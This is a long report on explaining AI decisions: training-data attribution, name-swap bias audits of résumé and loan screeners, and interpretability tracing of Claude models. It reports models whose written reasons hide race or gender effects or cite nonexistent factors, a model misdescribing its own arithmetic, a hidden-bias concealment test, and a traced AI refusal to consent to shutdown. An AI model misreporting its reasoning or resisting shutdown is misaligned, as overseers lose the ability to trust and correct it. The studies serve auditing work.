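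The reply justifies the method but makes it much less useful for explaining decisions. An applicant who wants to know whether the screener would have rejected them if certain old decisions had been left out of its training data is asking what a retrained model would do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, still says that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

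### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the reinterpreted version to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work had 300 million parameters. For the largest of the four, the full table H would have contained about 2.7 × 10^21 numbers, so they used an approximation that treats each layer separately. In most experiments they searched at least 10 million passages, only a fraction of the training text.

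Influence was spread over many passages, and none dominated. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. But when the output was a famous quotation, the top passages contained that quotation, which suggests that the method can detect plain copying.

The researchers traced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. A model larger than any of theirs, with additional training, had written the answer, and they estimated which training passages would make their own models more likely to produce the same words. For the smallest model, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were about subjects like Anglican bishops. For the largest, they included a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal asks why its crew has to leave, and a story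 about a man close to death in a desert. These two passages look like plausible sources, but the estimates do not show whether they influenced the model that wrote the answer.

They also noticed that influence depended heavily on word order. They made up a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and estimated how much various sentences influenced a model's ability to complete it with the name. Rewordings had a strong influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no difference, so what remained came from the name alone. Translations showed the same pattern. One passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin translation. Putting the Mandarin first cut this to 0.030, not much more than the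 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues tested how well their estimates answered the small-adjustment question, but did not test them against retraining. The word-order result therefore describes the finished models' sensitivity, and training from scratch might have produced a different one.

### Searching for the same words

A much faster approach is to look for training documents that contain the same words as the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

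It is this fast because the developers sorted the text in advance. They took every position in the training text, treated everything from there onward as one entry, and put the entries in alphabetical order. If the training text were only "the scan shows fluid near the heart", the sorted list would be:

```
fluid near the heart
heart
near the heart
scan shows fluid near the heart
shows fluid near the heart
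the heart
the scan shows fluid near the heart
```

Suppose a model writes "the scan shows air", which falls alphabetically between the last two entries. The entry that shares the most opening words with this phrase must be one of those two neighbors, so the tool compares the phrase with both and finds the match "the scan shows". Each comparison in the search for the right place rules out half of the remaining list, so searching 4.6 trillion entries takes only about 42 comparisons.

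OLMoTrace runs this search from every position in the answer at the same time. It keeps the longest matches, filters out those made up of common words, and shows up to ten documents for each remaining match.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as causes of the output. The model may have learned a phrase from thousands of other pages, so removing the ones on the screen would not change the output. It may also have learned a fact from a page that words it differently, and the search would miss that page. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of longer pieces of code first if someone had renamed the variables.

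In the scan example, the match covers everything except the finding. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found something similar when it used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's moral judgments. Of the words that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. A decision is a few words long, so its share was bound to be small, but someone who wants to know the reason for it would learn little from matches in the surrounding text.

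### How well predictions match retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) introduced MAGIC, the most accurate recent attribution method, for models trained with every random choice fixed. MAGIC works backward through the actual training run instead of using a formula that assumes training has reached its best point. At each step, it calculates how a small change in the weight of each example would have affected the final output, then adds up these effects. A pass covers every training example but only one output, so explaining another output requires another pass. Each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

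To test the method, researchers remove a random part of the training data, retrain, and compare the actual change in the model's error with the predicted one. They repeat this for many different removals and calculate a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the removals in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, ran new tests of MAGIC and of a cheaper version called SPELL, which they used to explain 500 outputs with 100 backward passes. Ilyas worked on both studies. The table also includes the test in which Li and colleagues removed single examples:

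| Test | Data removed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, small image classifier (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 1% | 0.96 |
| MAGIC, language model with 2 billion parameters (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 1% | 0.97 |
| MAGIC, small image classifier (Chen and colleagues) | 1% | 0.91 |
| MAGIC, small image classifier (Chen and colleagues) | 5% | 0.78 |
| MAGIC, language model with 92 million parameters (Chen and colleagues) | 1% or 5% | above 0.99 |
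| SPELL, the same two small models (Chen and colleagues) | 1% or 5% | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| LoRIF, small language model (Li and colleagues) | One example | 0.40 |

The best older methods scored 0.25 on the first test and no better than chance on the second, so MAGIC is a big advance. Researchers can use it to answer the retraining question about one specific model, which influence functions had failed to do for deep networks. But the image classifier test measured how well MAGIC predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the training data, or 500 pictures. This does not show that it can identify the few pictures that mattered most. The language model tests covered only fine-tuning, the additional training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, and not the far larger body of text from which the models first learned.

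Li and colleagues applied LoRIF, a faster form of influence function, to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Repeated retraining was not feasible at that size, so they trained the model for one more step on the examples LoRIF ranked highest and checked whether its answer became more likely. They also had another language model rate the top example for each of 1,000 answers, and it rated 16% of these examples completely irrelevant.

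A training example can influence an output without looking relevant to it. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, a search for similar content found more relevant examples than an older influence method did. But an extra training step on those examples raised the probability of the answer only about a quarter as much as a step on the influence method's examples. LoRIF also found one example that ranked first for many answers on sensitive subjects, including verbal abuse and a negligence case. In it, an assistant wrote the discriminatory speech a user had asked for, after adding a disclaimer. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the habit of complying with a disclaimer, which a search for similar wording would not have revealed.

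In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why influence methods miss relevant documents. They taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each one from. A standard method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. A plain search for shared words did well throughout, partly because the invented names were distinctive.

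Part of the problem was that the usual gradient shrinks when a model predicts a word confidently. If the model gives the right word a probability of 99%, the gradient is multiplied by 1 − 0.99, or 0.01, so the word that states the fact may hardly count. Averaging over the whole document dilutes that word's contribution further. Yu and colleagues removed this multiplier and counted only the highest-scoring words, which increased the share of sources found by between 35 and 72 percentage points across several methods.

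### What an applicant or patient could learn

A list of influential examples could help expose a fault in the data. If the old applications that most influenced a rejection all came from the December when the company froze hiring, the applicant would have good reason to suspect that the model had learned a shortcut. But if the listed applicants all had an employment gap and no referral, the list would not show which fact led to this rejection, whereas a counterfactual test would, with far less computation.

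Tracing would be less helpful to the pneumonia patients with asthma. The most influential records behind a low risk score might well be those of other people with asthma who survived because of intensive care, so a list of those records would make the score look justified. For a chest X-ray, a list full of pneumonia cases from Mount Sinai might mean that the network had recognized either the hospital or the disease. To find out which, researchers would still have to alter the image or trace the computation inside the network.

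A short list of the most influential training documents may leave out most of the influence on an output, if that influence is spread as widely as Grosse and colleagues found. The list would also contain other people's applications or medical records, which a company or hospital could not simply hand over.

All these methods need the training data, and MAGIC also needs the code and a way to reproduce the training run exactly. Most companies do not release their data. Liu and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace can work for any model whose operator has the full training data, so a company could search its own data and share the results. The applicant would then have to trust that the company had searched everything.

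## Language models that screen résumés: decisions, stated reasons and hidden factors

The recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned in the 2010s rated applicants from one to five stars without giving reasons. It had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reported that the tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". Amazon made the software neutral to the terms it had found, but could not rule out others, and had disbanded the team by early 2017.

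Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model for a decision and the reasons for it. The reasons often come as a chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. With a faithful one, a rejected applicant would have little need for the training data or the parameters. Researchers have tested faithfulness by changing the name on a résumé and comparing both the decisions and the stated reasons.

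### The same résumé under two names

For *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave each of 111 information technology workers' résumés names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and changed nothing else. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs about fairness.

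In a basic version of the test, these instructions seemed to work, and interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about one percentage point in the commercial models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture copied from Meta's careers page. The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions:

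| Model | Basic prompt | Meta details | Meta details, with written reasoning | Meta details, with written reasoning and "top 10%" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

The first two Claude columns come from Claude Sonnet 4, and the last two come from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected almost everyone under the "top 10%" rule.

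The largest average gap was about 12 points, for the open model Mistral Small, whose gap reached 15 points under one of the four instructions. Whenever the added details produced a bias, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. To test whether Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, Karvonen and Marks deleted those statements, and the gaps stayed about the same. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps.

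Differences in interview rates may partly explain these results. Gemini accepted about 80% of candidates in the basic test and 49% with the Meta details. When a model accepts nearly everyone, there are few borderline candidates for whom a name could change the decision, so a basic test may miss a preference that appears when the model is more selective. Selectivity can't be the only cause, because GPT-4o's gap was larger with the Meta details alone than under the much stricter "top 10%" rule.

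Asking for written reasoning also changed the results. Karvonen and Marks describe the bias as gone in the third column, which is accurate for Gemini but overstated for GPT-4o. The bias returned for Claude and Gemini when the prompt told them to accept only the best tenth of applicants. An employer who tested a prompt and then changed one sentence could not assume that the result still held.

### Sixty-three changed decisions

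Karvonen and Marks then examined the models' stated reasons. They told Claude Sonnet 4, a model trained to reason before answering, that more than 200 people had applied for 20 interviews. It recommended interviews for 39% of candidates, with rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender on 63 résumés, but its written reasoning did not acknowledge either one in any of these cases. For the other commercial models, the researchers searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and again found no mention of race or gender.

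One of the résumés describes a long career in military IT. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview, and its reasoning mentioned the government background and unpolished format but described the skills as transferable. When the name was Todd Baker, the model recommended rejection, and its reasoning included the same strengths and weaknesses but ended with the conclusion that someone without experience at a modern technology company might not be in the top tier.

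Each explanation sounds sensible on its own. A lawyer who saw only Baker's rejection would find a plausible reason for it and nothing to suggest that the name had mattered. The evidence that it did comes from running the same résumé again with a different name. Both race and gender changed between the two runs, so a tester would have to run the résumé a third time with only one of them altered to separate their effects.

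### Whether a gap is more than chance

A name can also tip a borderline decision for reasons unrelated to race, such as some quirk in how the model handles that particular name. Researchers therefore need many pairs, and they commonly analyze them with McNemar's test. Suppose a tester runs 200 résumés twice, once with a Black-sounding name and once with a white-sounding one:

| | White name: interview | White name: reject |
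|---|---|---|
| **Black name: interview** | 100 | 22 |
| **Black name: reject** | 8 | 70 |

The interview rate is 61% with the Black names and 54% with the white ones, a gap of seven points. In 170 pairs the decision stayed the same, so those pairs don't help to tell which name did better. The other 30 changed. If race made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and a split of 22 to 8 would be unusual. McNemar's test measures how unusual:

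```
(|22 − 8| − 1)² / (22 + 8) = 13² / 30 = 5.6
```

The 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. Chance alone produces a result above 3.84 about 5% of the time and one of 5.6 or more about 2% of the time, so the tester has fairly good evidence that the names mattered.

The test does not identify which people were affected. If unrelated quirks cause about as many changes in one direction as in the other, they could account for all 8 of the smaller group and roughly 8 of the 22. Likewise, the difference in interview rates is good evidence that race or gender influenced Claude's decisions, but some of its decisions on the 63 résumés may have changed for other reasons.

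### Factors nobody had listed

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. Amazon's engineers had no such list, which is why they could not be sure they had found every term. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its reasons. Their method needs only black-box access:

1. They sort the applications into ten groups of similar texts and take three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes factors that might sway a biased reader. It does not see any of the decisions.
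2. A second model writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or removes it. A third discards factors whose two versions also differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes its reasoning.
4. Another model reads the reasoning wherever the decision changed. If more than 30% of these cases cite the factor as a ground for the decision, the researchers drop it, because it isn't hidden. They also drop factors that the reasoning cites that often for unaltered applications.
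5. McNemar's test determines whether the remaining changes lean in one direction.

If a researcher tested 90 irrelevant factors at the 5% level, four or five would look significant by luck. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of factors they test. With 90 factors, a result passes only if chance would produce it less than 0.06% of the time, so the 22-to-8 split would fail. A split of 220 to 80 among 2,000 pairs would pass easily, with a McNemar result of 64. The method starts with 200 applications and adds more in stages, stopping early when the evidence is strong or a factor has almost no chance of passing.

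The study covered seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The tasks were hiring (1,336 résumés), loan approval (2,500 applications) and university admissions (1,500 applications). Every model had at least one hidden factor. In hiring, these factors typically changed acceptance rates by three to five percentage points. Five of the seven models favored women in hiring, and five favored candidates with Black-sounding names or affiliations. Across all three tasks, every hidden gender effect favored women and every hidden race effect favored minorities.

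One loan application came from a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the income was inconsistent with his job, mentioned possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan. Over 1,490 applications, this change in ethnicity shifted Claude's approval rate by six percentage points, and Claude cited ethnicity in its reasoning in 1.7% of the cases where the decision changed.

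The search also found factors that a standard audit of race and gender would have missed. QwQ-32B favored applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. Both Gemma models approved more loans when the application used formal language or error-free English. In hiring, good English had a much larger effect on one Gemma model, 21.5 points, but it didn't count as hidden there because it appeared in the model's reasoning 79% of the time.

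The researchers tested the method by instructing a Gemma model to apply 20 biases, each in both directions, and to conceal them. The method found 34 of the 40 and got the direction right every time. However, it can find only factors that the first model proposes, and it can't determine whether a factor is unfair. By the researchers' definition, reasoning that dismisses a factor as irrelevant still counts as citing it. Under the 30% rule, a model could therefore be influenced by ethnicity, state that ethnicity was irrelevant and still be classed as open about its influence.

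Grok's reasoning mentioned demographics far more often than the other models' did, sometimes as an argument for admitting a student. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, but readers can't tell from that statement alone whether the background was irrelevant to the decision.

### When written reasoning is more informative

The reasons a language model gives when screening résumés may be an especially poor guide to how it decided. On a hard problem, a model may need its written steps, much as someone multiplying two long numbers on paper needs the intermediate results. An error in those steps is then likely to produce a wrong answer, so a reader can learn something from them about how the model reached its answer. But a model can accept or reject a résumé in one word, so any reasons it writes may be unnecessary to the decision, and a mixed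 résumé contains plausible reasons for either result.

In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues distinguished reasoning text that does part of the computation from text that only rationalizes an answer. They argue that monitoring the text is more useful when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. Karvonen and Marks suggest the same explanation for their own results but did not compare easy and hard tasks. Arcuschin and colleagues add that reasoning can be necessary and still incomplete. For example, a loan officer's arithmetic might be correct and essential but not show why the officer doubted one applicant's income and accepted another's.

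The hiring results don't fit neatly into either category. Asking for reasoning reduced the racial gap in the Meta test, so it affected the decisions. When the gap returned, the stated reasons still didn't mention race. Written reasoning can evidently influence a decision without including every other factor that influenced it.

James Chua and Owain Evans found that models trained specifically to reason acknowledged a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, 59% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary models. Arcuschin and colleagues did not find the same improvement with factors that occur naturally in loan applications. They compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built from the same base, and each had three hidden factors. In both models, about 97% of the factors that significantly changed decisions were cited in the reasoning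 often enough to pass the 30% mark. A planted hint may be easier to acknowledge than a preference acquired in training, but one pair of models on one task is too little evidence to establish this.

The 97% figure supports reading the reasoning, since most of the factors that affected these loan decisions were mentioned there. But the few left out included race and gender, which an auditor would care about most. A mention of an applicant's ethnicity gives the auditor something to investigate, but without one, the auditor still has to change the ethnicity and run the application again to see whether the decision changes.

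### Better candidates, reworded résumés and newer models

A screener can treat groups equally and still choose badly. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models could identify the better of two candidates. From real job advertisements, they generated résumés that met every requirement, then added or removed one to three qualifications to make variants, so they knew which candidate was stronger. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 98 to 99% of pairs that differed by three qualifications, but in only 83 to 93% of pairs that differed by one. Most of their mistakes were refusals to choose, and an employer could pass those cases to a human recruiter.

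The researchers also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates and let them choose neither. Some models chose one anyway and gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés were formatted similarly. A model's stated reasons can therefore cite a nonexistent factor, as well as omit a real one.

The presentation of a résumé can affect a model's decision more than it should. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote résumés for 102 invented candidates, then reworded or rearranged them without changing the qualifications. Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared candidates' scores before and after the changes. Between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons changed. The paper calls these reversals, but its measure also counts a change from a tie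 to a slight preference. The largest model had about eight billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading models. But at least in small models, a single changed decision is weak evidence about race, because presentation alone can change a decision.

The direction of racial bias has changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name, and asked for one-word answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored white names by 2.1 percentage points. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443 (McNemar statistic 186). The models released since then either favored Black names, by up to 3.0 percentage points, or showed no clear preference. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. Castleman and colleagues also found negligible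 differences in GPT-5 when they forced it to choose between equally qualified candidates.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected a bias learned from human writing and then got closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they did not test what caused the change. Their prompt also contained no description of the company's culture and no instruction to be selective, the two additions that brought out bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests. A clean result for GPT-5.4-mini on this prompt is encouraging, but employers would still need to test the model on the prompts they use.

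*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with a product sold by the researchers' own employer, Eightfold, on about 10,000 real applications with the names removed. GPT-4o gave passing scores to 77% of Asian applicants, 69% of white applicants and 66% of Black applicants. Karvonen and Marks had found that GPT-4o favored Black candidates when résumés were identical. Both results can be right, because real applicants differ in experience, education and much else. The passing rates show which groups do worse under the screener, which matters to rejected applicants and regulators, but not which facts lowered the scores.

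### Taking race out of the activations

A résumé without a name can still contain clues to the candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous résumés, listing membership in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. Mistral Small and the smaller Gemma 3 model both recommended interviews for candidates from the Black colleges about 7.6 percentage points more often.

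A college can suggest more than race, so this doesn't prove that race was the reason. Better evidence came from a method called affine concept editing, which changes a model's activations while it reads. It requires white-box access, so the researchers used it only on open models. The calculation below uses two activations instead of thousands, and the numbers are invented:

1. Run the model on texts about white people and on otherwise similar texts about Black people, and average the activations for each group. Say the averages are (6, 2) and (3, 6).
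2. Subtract one from the other to get the direction in which the groups differ, (3, −4), and shrink it to length 1, which gives (0.6, −0.8). The full method first divides each number by how much that activation normally varies.
3. Find each group's position along this direction. For the white average it is 0.6 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = 2, and for the Black average it is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 6 = −3. The midpoint is −0.5.
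4. Whenever the model reads a résumé, move its activations along this direction to the midpoint, and leave everything else as it was.

Suppose a résumé produces the activations (2, 4) with a Black-sounding name and (3.5, 2) with a white-sounding one. Their positions along the direction are −2 and 0.5. Moving the first up by 1.5 and the second down by 1 turns both into (2.9, 2.8), so the rest of the model receives the same input for both. In a real model, a name may also change activations in other directions, so some difference can remain.

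The researchers applied this at every layer and every word, for race and gender together. They had calculated the directions from an unrelated set of invented scenarios, not from the résumés. The table shows the results with the Meta details, again averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap favors Black candidates, and the last column is the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

| Model | Racial gap, before and after | Share interviewed, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
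|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 40% → 33% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 54% → 67% | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 83% → 87% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 80% → 79% | 75.7% → 75.2% |

The gaps almost disappeared, and three of the four models lost little general ability. The averages slightly overstate the method's success. After the correction, Mistral still favored white candidates by 3.2 points under one instruction and Black candidates by 1.8 points under another.

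The change in the share interviewed, which Karvonen and Marks attribute mainly to the removal of bias, is more troubling. Removing bias can't fully explain the result for the smaller Gemma 3 model. Before the correction, it accepted about 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Afterwards it accepted about 67% of all candidates, a higher rate than either group had before. The correction seems to have made this model more lenient as well as more even-handed, and an employer would need to check whether it still chose the better candidates.

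The correction also shrank the college gap to about two points or less in all four models, although it used no information about colleges. This is a counterfactual test that changes the model's internals instead of the résumé. The result supports the view that the college line influenced the decisions partly by suggesting race, which the written reasons alone could not have established.

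## Reading a model's internals: a diagnosis traced and an audit benchmark

Karvonen and Marks could edit race out of a résumé screener's activations because they had decided in advance to look for it. Someone reading a program can follow a decision from beginning to end without first guessing what influenced it, although even experts overlook errors. Brant Fries, for example, worked through the Arkansas rules step by step until he reached the group that Ethel Jacobs belonged in. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have tried to trace decisions this way in a neural network.

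### From neurons to readable features

A network's individual units, called neurons, rarely have one clear meaning. One neuron might respond to pregnancy, French verbs and tax law. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they have to spread each concept over many neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by building a more readable stand-in. A language model alternates between layers of neurons and attention layers, which move information from one word to another. The researchers train a replacement for the neuron layers, made of units they call features, to match the neurons' output while keeping as few features active as possible. A feature therefore often responds to one recognizable thing, and the researchers label it by reading the passages that activate it. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku,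 a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are typically active at each word.

The replacement is an imperfect copy. On passages where a smaller test model chose the right next word but wasn't very confident, its best replacement chose the same word only half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms for everything the replacement gets wrong, which makes the final outputs match exactly. But nobody can read the correction terms, and matching outputs don't prove that the replacement works like the original, since two screeners can agree about every past applicant while using different rules.

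The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features and the links between them. The strength of a link is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. With invented numbers, the links into a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, might look like this:

```
pregnancy         3 × 0.8 = 2.4
blood pressure    2 × 0.6 = 1.2
headache          1 × 0.2 = 0.2
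correction term             0.3
total input               = 4.1
```

Pregnancy accounts for 2.4 of the 4.1, or 59%. The links add up this neatly only because the researchers hold the attention layers fixed at their values for this prompt.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers keep only the features that contribute most to the output, which typically cuts the number of features tenfold and loses about 20% of the explanation. They then group similar features by hand, so the final diagram depends partly on their judgment.

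Because the graph describes the replacement, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the features' activations in the original and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it output "Austin". The graph suggested that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model output "Sacramento".

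### A diagnosis in steps

The same researchers gave the model a short medical case and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about if they could ask about only one. The patient was a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a word that did not appear in the prompt.

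The graph traced the answer through several steps:

1. Words in the prompt activated features for pregnancy, the pain, the headache, high blood pressure and the liver results.
2. These activated features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure.
3. They also activated features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.
4. The preeclampsia features activated features for its other symptoms, including the two in the model's most likely answers.

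The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for its symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in the model's second diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

A counterfactual test on the prompt could have shown that the pregnancy mattered, but not that it mattered because it led the model to preeclampsia. The rationale the model wrote after answering also named preeclampsia. The trace confirmed this stated reason, which the text alone could not have done.

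This was a textbook case with an obvious diagnosis, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against using it to justify trusting medical answers without an expert. Their findings were less clear in another case, where a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model produced a question about chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure, which the symptoms explained well, and for a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, which they hardly explained at all. Asking about chest pain is a good way to tell the two apart, but the researchers could not determine whether that was why the model produced the question.

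### An addition that the model misdescribed

When the researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, it answered 95. When they asked how it had reached that answer, it gave the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

The graph showed a different method, with two parallel calculations. One estimated the size of the answer at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, and a feature for "6 plus 9" led to a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where the model gave its account, and found the same features.

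They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many descriptions of the carrying method, so it can reproduce one whether or not it uses the method. This explanation is harder to doubt than a bad excuse for rejecting a job applicant, because the carrying method gives the right answer. A paper from July 2026, summarized in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, reports that Claude can describe only a small set of its internal representations, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. The steps of an addition may be part of that automatic processing.

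The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a task that wasn't explicitly arithmetic, predicting the publication year of volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed to 1998. The "6 plus 9" feature works like a subroutine that a program calls from many places, which is the closest the method comes to reading code.

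### Where the tracing breaks down

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small part of what the model did.

One reason the method fails is that it holds attention fixed. The researchers gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and it correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph showed that the answer came from features active just after "(B)", but not how the model had recognized 1945 as correct. Explaining that would have required information about attention, and Anthropic's researchers have since extended the method to recover some of it. A graph of a hiring decision could have the same gap if the model decided by comparing a line in the résumé with one in the job description.

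The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can explain an answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a well-known paper he did not write. The model has features that lead it to say it can't answer. These are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to do this, although the model lacked information about his papers. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, since a graph of the wrong answer would not have shown the suppressed features.

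Someone who reads a program's rules can work out what it does with any input, as a tester could with the miniature Arkansas flowchart. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, and even when the method works, a trained researcher needs an hour or two to understand the graph. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare this work to biology rather than engineering because nobody designed the mechanisms they study.

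Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that, as a result, a safety audit might catch a problem by luck, but finding nothing would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

### Activations turned into sentences

Newer methods use a language model to describe activations in words instead of a diagram. An activation oracle takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports state-of-the-art results on auditing tasks such as uncovering knowledge that a model withholds. But an oracle's answers can be vague or made up. It can also appear to read a model's internal state when it has only inferred what the prompt said. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from changing the training data to reduce these problems. Giving the oracle activations from several layers at once brought no substantial benefit.

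An oracle learns from questions with known answers, but such answers are hard to get for a model's internals. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together without needing known answers. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If it succeeds, the text must contain much of the activation's information. Their pairs of models scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is the score for always guessing the average activation and 1 is the score for rebuilding every activation perfectly.

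The method helped Anthropic trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. The researchers therefore searched the training data for a cause and found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. As in the pneumonia project, examining the model helped researchers find a pattern in the data, but they used its activations because, unlike the pneumonia model, it was not readable.

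The texts also contain false statements. The text for a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the texts for recurring themes rather than details. They also tested whether the texts describe something that affects the output. In one text, they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the edited text back into activations and used the difference to alter the model. The rhyme changed about half the time.

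A more basic weakness is that a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the text is true. Before the main training, the first model learns to write from another model's guesses about what the activations contain. In a later test on a small open model, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced those guesses with entirely implausible statements. The trained pair still rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal pair, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The two models can evidently pass information through sentences that mean something different to a human reader. An auditor therefore has to check each claim in another way, as Anthropic did by looking at the training data.

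### How much access an audit needs

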